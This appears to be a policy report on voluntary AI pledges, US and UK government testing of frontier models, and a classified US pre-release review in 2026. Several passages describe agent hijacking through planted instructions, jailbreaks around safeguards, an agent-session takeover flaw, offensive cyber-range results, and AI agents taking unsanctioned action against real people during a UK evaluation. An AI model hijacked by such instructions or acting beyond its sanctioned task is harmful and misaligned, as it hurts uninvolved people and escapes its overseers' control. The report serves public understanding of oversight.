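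The Accord also has no penalties. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would appoint somebody to oversee it and a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". The AP also reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the Accord or had previously promised to.

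Wang and colleagues recommended in 2025 that future pledges be precise, fit each signatory's role in the industry and allow the public to verify them. They suggested, for example, that each company publish a report six months after signing. The Accord falls short on public verification, and it is imprecise because it calls for "robust" controls without defining them. It fits its signatories better than the 2023 commitments did, because it applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models. The 2023 commitments included protecting model weights, even for some companies that hardly developed any models. A six-month report on the Accord would be due at the end of March 2027, but the companies have not promised one.

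### The December milestones

On 3 December 2026 the administration's AI task force met the companies and set the Accord's first deadlines. CNA (2026) quotes most of the White House statement on the meeting. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, includes another sentence from the statement, on the plan for technical controls.

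| Deadline | What the companies are to do | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | "Agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | "Agreed", but only to announce a plan |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for their controls | "Committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance with the Accord | "Will aim to" |

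The technical controls are the only layer that could directly stop a model from breaking into another company's servers, but by the end of December the companies only have to produce a plan for introducing them. The deadlines are also in an odd order, because the companies are to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the auditors to check. An auditor could help design the standards during that month, but it would then be judging its own work.

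The softest wording applies to the board committee that is supposed to receive the auditor's findings. A company could hire an auditor on time, postpone the committee meeting and still keep every firm commitment on the list.

None of these deadlines had passed by 4 December. The deadline for hiring an auditor should be the easiest to check, if the companies name the firms they choose.

### Arguments for and against pledges

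The best argument for pledges is speed. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which announced the second group of signatories, presented the pledges as steps that companies could take at once while officials prepared regulation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine similarly argued in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that binding rules would take time and that the commitments offered some accountability meanwhile. They were right about the delay, but more than three years later Congress has still not replaced the 2023 commitments with a general law on frontier models, so the stopgap has lasted much longer than it should. Pledges also take longer to carry out than to sign. After the Accord was signed, the White House took 65 days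 to announce the first deadlines.

Supporters also value flexibility. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the AP that the Accord tries to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in making models safer. This is a sensible aim when nobody yet knows which safeguards are best. But the 2023 wording was so loose that researchers reading the same documents often disagreed about whether a company had complied. Companies can experiment with different safeguards and still report precisely what they did. Anthropic partly did this by publishing a page that matches each of its commitments to the actions it has taken.

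Pledges can also draw on what the companies know. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that shares safety practices, averaged 74% in the 2025 study, against 41% for the other ten signatories. Membership may have helped, but the members also include the richest companies and those with the most experience building frontier models, so the scores can't show whether it did.

A pledge may serve as a draft for later law, and the Accord itself says that "it may make sense to codify these steps". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the companies' voluntary commitment with the White House as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, from June 2026, counts the White House commitments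 among the existing building blocks for federal rules. The record supports this argument only weakly, since neither set of pledges has yet become a federal statute. Pledges can also delay legislation by giving the impression that the problem has already been dealt with.

The main objection is that the companies judge their own compliance. Meta claimed that publishing material about its models met the information-sharing commitment, but Wang and colleagues counted only the sharing of information that was not already public. Salesforce, a business software company, claimed credit for a program that rewards outsiders for finding flaws, but did not specify that the program covered its AI systems. The Accord's external auditors could correct such claims in private, but outsiders would still have to rely on the company's account of the result.

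Critics of the Accord also doubt that promises can withstand competition. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society told the AP that reducing the harms of AI would take legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge is evidence that relying on promises is risky, though it doesn't prove that any particular law would work better.

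In principle, the Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken pledge as a deception of customers. But the agency would have to prove the promise was misleading, which is hard when a company has promised only "robust" controls and keeps its auditor's report private.

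## Government testing by agreement in the United States and Britain

Under the Accord, the companies hire their own auditors and do not have to show the government what the auditors find. Public bodies in the United States (CAISI) and Britain (the UK AI Security Institute, or UK AISI) also test frontier models, often before release. They depend on developers to supply unreleased models voluntarily, and they cannot block a release.

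### How a testing agreement works

A testing agreement begins with a memorandum of understanding between the developer and the government. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American memoranda in August 2024 with CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, CAISI would receive major new models from both companies before and after public release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. According to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*, companies can leave at any time, and CAISI has no power to subpoena documents or delay a launch.

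The developer then supplies a model. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure capabilities the safeguards might hide. Evaluators also need the version the public will get, so that they can try to make it misbehave and see how well its safeguards work.

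CAISI's staff do much of the testing, and evaluators from other parts of the government may join them. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies, gives regular feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities, which evaluators may need if the test questions draw on secret knowledge of weapons. However, CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations. The National Security Agency leads a separate classified process, which the next section covers.

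CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek is an example of its testing. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some were private tests that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. Private tests are harder for developers to prepare for because models can't learn the questions from the internet.

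One set of tests measured "agent hijacking", in which an attacker tries to divert an agent from its user's task with malicious instructions. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In another test, evaluators made plainly malicious requests using a common trick for getting around safeguards. The DeepSeek model complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

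After testing a partner's model, CAISI tells the company what it found, and the company decides what to do about it. NIST calls the resulting changes "voluntary product improvements". In September 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser and other software on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with agent hijacking could have taken control of the agent's session and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

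This benefited the public, but it was also an easy case. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to fix a flaw that let strangers impersonate its customers, and the repair was quick. We can't infer from it what a company would do about a finding that required it to postpone a launch by three months.

In its two announcements, NIST mentions research, feedback to the companies and a better understanding within government, but it does not promise to make any results public. CAISI can therefore fulfil its side of an agreement without publishing anything.

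### CAISI's agreements from 2024 to 2026

In June 2025 the Trump administration removed "safety" from the institute's name. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. The new mandate narrowed CAISI's testing for national security to "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

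The mandate also gave CAISI, which looks for dangers in American models, a role in promoting them. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's newest name, lists among the centre's duties guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and ensuring American dominance of international standards. When CAISI published the DeepSeek results, Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates". This promotional role does not make the measurements wrong, but it gives readers a reason to ask which others CAISI chose not to publish.

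On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of participating companies to five. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements, including some of advanced models that had not been released. NIST's count includes tests done after release, so it does not show how many models CAISI examined in time to influence a launch.

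The Commerce Department had removed the announcement by 11 May, and officials did not immediately explain why, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. A June Wall Street Journal article, available from Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cites people familiar with the matter who said White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI.

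### What weakened CAISI in 2026

CAISI receives $10 million a year, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* estimates its 2026 funds at about $15 million because it also has a $10 million government loan spread over two years. Either sum is small for this work. The computing alone for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack would have cost about 4% of CAISI's regular annual budget.

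CAISI also lost two directors in about three months. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, had given up valuable stock and moved across the country to take the job in April. The White House forced him out after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* repeats a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official told reporters everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has run CAISI alongside his main job since then, and in November it still had no permanent head.

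Burns's dismissal probably did more lasting damage than the vacancy. Most of the people best able to test frontier models work for the companies that make them. Anyone thinking of leaving such a company for CAISI now knows that they could lose the job within a week because of their former employer's quarrel with the president.

In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the executive order into effect. CAISI continued to test models and brief other agencies, and for a time it still published on Chinese models. Its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, judged the model's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. CAISI and UK AISI also published a joint assessment that month of Kimi K3, from the Chinese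 company Moonshot AI. By November, according to the Associated Press, CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

The exceptions in July suggest that officials worried less about publishing test methods than about publishing results on American models. The DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports all compare Chinese models with American ones, so they reveal a little about the American models. But they do not give an account of what the evaluators found when OpenAI or Anthropic gave them an unreleased model with its safeguards off. Under its old name, the centre had published two such accounts with its British counterpart in late 2024, one on an Anthropic model and one on an OpenAI model.

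Members of both parties in Congress objected to the halt. On 26 June Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers and warn American businesses about unsafe Chinese models. On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick to explain why both directors had left, why documents about the testing agreements had been removed and why reports were blocked. He also complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although it is supposed to study them under the administration's AI Action Plan.

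CAISI also seems to have had little influence on the year's main decisions about particular models, although it had access that outside evaluators usually lack. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline and that officials briefed Fall on its abilities, but that the outcome depended mostly on a struggle among the president's advisers.

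### Would moving closer to the president help?

In October the White House planned to take more direct control of CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move there and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage CAISI. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

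Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Supporters reply that being close to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. The dispute over Mythos lends the supporters some support, because if a handful of presidential advisers will decide what happens to a model anyway, they should at least hear from the people who tested it.

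British experience also suggests that a testing institute can be close to the government and still publish. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and the institute publishes regularly. But in Washington, CAISI would answer to Cairncross, one of the officials who told it to stop publishing. The arrangement is also informal, which makes it hard for Congress to establish who ordered a change to a report. It may well give CAISI more influence inside the government, but the public is unlikely to learn more from it.

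CAISI would need help from Congress to get more money. Transformer describes a House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would write CAISI's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that a House budget rule currently allows. A statute would make it harder to abolish CAISI or change its duties without a vote. It would not stop the White House from replacing a director or holding back a report unless Congress also wrote rules on those matters.

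OpenAI has urged the government to give CAISI more resources and responsibilities. This support is useful, but the company gives up little by offering it as long as CAISI cannot block a release. Accepting publication of the test results would be clearer evidence that a company wants a stronger tester.

### UK AISI's resources and access

UK AISI began testing frontier models in November 2023. By Transformer's count in July 2026, it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press puts its budget at about eight times CAISI's. The two comparisons are consistent, because Transformer starts from CAISI's $15 million and the Associated Press from its regular $10 million, and they imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. That budget pays for grants to outside researchers, which a later section covers, as well as testing.

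| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funds | $10 million, or about $15 million in 2026 with the loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Leadership | Acting director since July 2026 | Interim director appointed in September 2025 |
| Public test results in mid-2026 | Chinese models, with American ones for comparison | American and Chinese models, and an incident in its own testing |
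| Weaknesses credited to it in developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | None | Several |

The last row deserves some caution because developers write their own system cards. A company could leave out a flaw that CAISI had found, perhaps because CAISI had asked it to or because the finding was classified. Still, OpenAI was willing to credit CAISI publicly in the ChatGPT Agent case in 2025.

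UK AISI has no more legal power over developers than CAISI, but companies have sometimes given it extensive access. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given the institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, models without the usual refusals, and the written reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse. It said it had also switched off some layers of protection so that testers could attack the others separately. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in the company's defences against biological misuse.

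The company also sets the schedule, so UK AISI had only a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A large staff helps when time is short because several teams can work at once, but some questions require time and repeated attempts more than additional staff.

UK AISI does not publish everything it finds either. With good reason, it sends detailed descriptions of how to defeat a safeguard to the developer instead of publishing them. Its first public analysis of trends across the models it had tested, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, covered two years of work.

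### What the public learned from two British reports

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company had an interest in how people received that claim, and few outsiders had the access to the model needed to check it. UK AISI tested the model and published its results.

UK AISI uses two kinds of cyber test. It describes the first as narrow tasks, each of which tests a specific skill at one of four levels of difficulty. The second requires the model to carry out a long attack from start to finish on a simulated network, called a cyber range. The difference is important because a model may be good at each step of an attack and still fail to complete one that has thirty steps.

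Mythos Preview succeeded 68.6% of the time on average on the hardest set of narrow tasks. The institute later ran the same tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 71.4%, according to the Korean news site Digital Today. GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve one task that the institute estimated would take a human expert about 12 hours.

GPT-5.5 also completed a 32-step simulated break-in at a company, without human help, in two of ten attempts. An expert would need about 20 hours for it. With so few attempts, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. No model had succeeded in a second simulation, of an attack on industrial control systems.

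The comparison between the two models is the most useful result for policymakers. Neither company could have made it credibly, since each has a reason to favour its own model and would not normally have access to a version of the other's with the safeguards removed. A gap of less than three percentage points suggests the two models were about equally capable on these tasks. The American government was treating Mythos as a special case at the time, and the British figures gave outsiders a reason to doubt that restricting one company's model would keep this level of ability from becoming generally available.

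The other report concerned the institute's own conduct. In August, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation. It promised to explain its findings, what the incident meant and how it was responding.

The incident shows that government testing carries risks. Evaluators have to give a model tools and often remove its safeguards, so a containment failure can harm people who never agreed to take part, much as OpenAI's tests harmed Hugging Face. Public testers therefore need the same kind of outside scrutiny as developers. The institute published its report, which gave critics evidence against it and gave other testers a reason to check their own containment. Under its current instructions, CAISI might report a similar accident only to the White House and the company.

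### Why the two bodies tell the public such different amounts

Voluntary access cannot explain the difference, because the same companies give both bodies access, and OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to work with UK AISI even though it publishes results on their models. Lack of money explains some of it, because CAISI has fewer people to turn test results into reports that are safe to release. But CAISI produced a 21-page report on GLM-5.2 on the same budget, a month after officials told it to stop publishing.

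The order from the White House is the most direct cause. An underlying cause is that the two governments can do different things with a test result. Washington can act privately, by calling a chief executive, imposing export controls or withholding a contract. Officials with those options may see a public report as a nuisance that alerts adversaries or embarrasses an American company. Britain has far less leverage over companies based in California. Publishing reliable numbers is one of the few ways it can influence them, and doing so also gives other governments a reason to take its institute seriously. This second explanation is an inference from the two governments' positions, but it fits how each has behaved.

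If Anthropic stopped supplying CAISI, the US government would lose its early access to new models and its access to versions without safeguards. It could still restrict the company's products, as it did with Mythos, but it would know less about them. The public would hardly notice, since CAISI was not publishing results on unreleased American models.

UK AISI would lose more. It could still test Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, as it has with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and test released American models as an ordinary customer, with the safeguards on. But it would lose early warning and the comparisons between companies that make its reports valuable. CAISI might pass on some results under the two bodies' agreement to share research and testing, if the developer's terms allowed it.

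Britain has one advantage over the United States. UK AISI regularly publishes results on leading models, so journalists and rival companies would soon ask why a new model was missing, whereas a company could leave CAISI without anyone outside the government finding out.

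## The secret US review of models before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, creating a classified review of models' hacking abilities alongside CAISI's unclassified testing. The review lets security agencies examine the most capable models before release, but nobody has to tell the public what the agencies find.

### What the order sets up

The White House published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gives the work to the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian ones. They had 60 days, until 1 August.

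Their first task was to develop classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has reached that level, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the order's definition.

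The second task was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, are meant to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get a similar tool.

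Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, although press accounts often describe a 30-day review before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may then have exclusive access. It also sets no minimum review period, only the 30-day maximum, so a company could hand over a model for three days and still be taking part.

The government wants to use these models as well as examine them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that on 5 June Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The order calls for limits on how the government may use a model during the review, but the framework meant to contain them is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the NSA may use an unreleased model in its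 own operations.

Section 3(c) bars reading any of this as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the administration could not have imposed such a system by executive order anyway without a statute. But section 3(c) applies only to section 3. Section 5 gives companies no rights they could enforce in court, and it preserves every power that agencies hold under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

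### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter from the government arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It ordered the company to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

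The letter did not explain the security concern. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites public reporting that another American company had told senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of such a method, known as a "jailbreak", which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said a demonstration had found a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

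Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the finding look minor, but its account has some outside support. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, quotes a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings and thought the questions were ones ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic also said that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. If so, cooperating with government testers did not protect the company from a shutdown three days after release.

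On 26 June Commerce let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the government had worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned, which suggests that the controls led to some improvement. But the two sides negotiated in private, and the government published no findings that would let outsiders judge whether it had found a real weakness or imposed the controls by mistake.

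The shutdown also harmed security. CEPA, a think tank on relations between the United States and Europe, argues that it hurt cyber defenders who had been using the models and angered European governments. Five Democratic senators add in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that the share price of one Chinese AI developer roughly doubled after the suspension. The rise may have had other causes, but customers who lost a model overnight have reason to look for one that the US government cannot shut off.

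### Is access to a model an export?

Export controls usually work through public lists of goods and technologies that need a licence. Commerce can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately that it now needs a licence for something the public rules allow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before it published a general rule. The government keeps the letters confidential. Bloomberg published this one on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

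Commerce cited a statute and a regulation:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations allows Commerce to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

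The regulation is a poor basis for the letter because it covers particular countries, while Commerce applied it to foreigners everywhere. A paralegal in Canada therefore needed the same licence as a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some reason to worry about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds.

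It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. When a customer in Toronto asks Fable a question, the question goes to Anthropic's servers and an answer comes back, but the customer never receives the weights or the source code. Inside the United States, giving a foreigner controlled technology or source code counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if the company has released it to them. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access does not count as a release. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. A bill now in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think Commerce lacks that power.

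The Harvard essay predicts that Commerce will cite distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers to an enormous number of questions, to argue that enough access could amount to handing over the technology. The essay counters that engineers can also work backwards from an ordinary finished program to its source code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export.

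Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, is more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he judged its legal authority plausible but found the facts unclear. He has suggested that an individual answer from a model might be controlled technology, for instance if it contained information needed to build a controlled item. This is a better theory than distillation, because the user clearly receives the answer. But Commerce's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers or items.

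On balance, the critics have the stronger case about ordinary customers. Their case is weaker for Anthropic's foreign engineers who work directly with the weights, because the Harvard essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release. Oddly, Commerce included Anthropic's foreign employees among the first people it exempted on 26 June, while Fable's customers had to wait.

A customer of Anthropic with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, asking a federal court to throw out the directive. Such a case is hard to win, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce from most of the usual court review of agency decisions, and a challenger has to show the department exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which gave the court less reason to rule. A company that receives such a directive has to obey it the same evening, even if a judge might overturn it months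 later.

### GPT-5.6 and the charge of licensing

OpenAI had planned an ordinary public launch for GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, it released the model only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. It had told the government which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, began his announcement with "Bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a public release. OpenAI released the model to the public the next day, 13 days after the limited release.

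*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a paper from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The government decided what standard a model had to meet, who could use it early and when everyone else could. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so a request from the same officials carried an implied threat.

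Critics on the right reached the same conclusion. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a system of involuntary preapproval and says that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute spoke of a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "opaque" and "almost vibes-based" in remarks to Politico quoted by PYMNTS.

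The critics are right that the effect is licensing. Altman's message makes it fairly clear that OpenAI would not have chosen the delay, and the Anthropic letter required a licence. However, OpenAI described the limited launch as a short-term step and the best route to a wider release, and nobody has produced an order that compelled it. A company might also prefer a two-week delay to being blamed for a serious cyberattack. If anything, "licensing" is too generous a word, since under an ordinary licensing law, applicants know what standard they must meet, how long a decision will take and how to appeal.

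The agencies had not finished the framework when this happened. The framework might have replaced improvised pressure with a regular procedure, which both OpenAI and the White House described as the aim.

### A framework that companies could read but not copy

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials showed the final version to companies including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that the officials had not let anyone scan or photograph it, so even the companies that had seen it were working largely from memory.

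Outsiders know about the review mostly from leaks. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, people briefed on the meetings said the framework covered only "closed" models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and only those with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The framework did not clearly define either condition. One source told Axios in September that the government's definition came down to "you know what I mean". The government would store a model in a high-security environment, restrict access to it and log everyone who used it. Several officials, rather than a single agency, would carry out the review.

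Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This makes sense for testing what customers will get, but the government may not see a model until the company has been using it internally for months. The framework also did not include a process for publicly reporting incidents that occur before release, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

Excluding open models leaves out some strong competitors. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who said the framework was never the right tool for models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. That is true, since Moonshot has no reason to seek the US government's approval and anybody can download the model's weights. But excluding such models limits what the review can achieve, because delaying an American model by a month protects hospitals and banks only if no comparable model is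 already available.

| | The government | Companies in the process | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tests and threshold | Knows them | Told "as appropriate" | Classified |
| The framework | Has the text | Some have read it | Leaked details only |
| Results for a particular model | Knows them | Told "as appropriate" | No duty to publish |
| How to become a trusted partner | Decides jointly | Decide jointly on their own models | No published criteria |

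The White House had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unreleased on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unknown about it, and no report of its publication had appeared by 4 December. The administration's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October, must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The White House could publish the framework when that report is due, in early February 2027, but is not required to.

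The government therefore learned more about AI models through the order, but the public did not. The public even lost a source of information, because soon after Trump signed the order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. A bank choosing a model cannot find out whether the model passed the review, failed it or never went through it. The administration's AI task force did offer a reassurance about cryptography, the methods that keep data secret, when it met the companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the conclusion that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This may well be correct, but the quoted statement gave no evidence, so the public has to trust the government and the industry that made the discoveries.

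### What the government can reasonably keep secret

The administration has said little about its reasons for secrecy. The official who announced that the framework was finished told Axios that its being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone.

The case for classifying the tests themselves is nevertheless strong. A realistic test of hacking ability may use unfixed flaws in real software, or methods that the NSA has learned from its own operations. Publishing these would help attackers. Developers could also train their models to do badly on published questions and so stay below the threshold. A foreign intelligence service could learn from detailed results which American model was most worth stealing.

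Supporters also see value in having a government test at all. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that any mandatory system would need a benchmark that can show when a model has become dangerous, and that this is a firmer foundation than President Biden's 2023 order on AI provided.

These arguments do not apply to the framework. Its rules on confidentiality, deadlines and choosing partners contain no secrets about hacking, and the government has not classified them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The secrecy also undermines the government's purpose. Semafor reported industry concern that companies that had not been briefed might stay out because they did not know what they would be joining. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret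 AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies were the ones that had read the rules.

The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. This risk is a good reason for the access logs and secure storage in the leaked framework, and for letting Congress check that they work.

### Would the proposed repairs work?

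In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the consultant Michelle De Mooy accepts that reviewing dangerous models before release is reasonable. She proposes to judge the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions:

1. What makes a model covered?
2. How long can a review last, and what happens when the time runs out?
3. Who decides who gets early access, and by what criteria?
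4. How can a developer challenge a decision?
5. What will the public learn, and when?

For the first, De Mooy would publish the threshold and keep the tests classified. Export rules for encryption have worked this way for decades. They specify a key length in bits, so a company can tell whether the rules apply to its product while the government's methods stay secret.

The comparison is only partly convincing. A company can count the bits in an encryption key, but it cannot measure a model's hacking ability if the test is classified. The computing power used in training is easy to count, and several laws and bills use it, typically with a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. De Mooy herself treats such figures as a first screen, because more efficient methods can produce a dangerous model with less computing power, and further training can add abilities without crossing the threshold. Published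 cyber tests could serve as a second screen. For example, a rule might cover any model that can complete a simulated break-in like the one UK AISI uses, and the NSA could then run its secret tests on those models.

Even a perfect threshold would not have settled the Fable dispute, because nobody doubted that the model was capable. The government was worried about a way around the model's safeguards, so developers also need to know how serious a jailbreak must be before it justifies a shutdown. In their letter of 3 August, the senators asked the administration to explain within 30 days how it would tell isolated jailbreaks and fixable flaws from capabilities that create an unacceptable risk.

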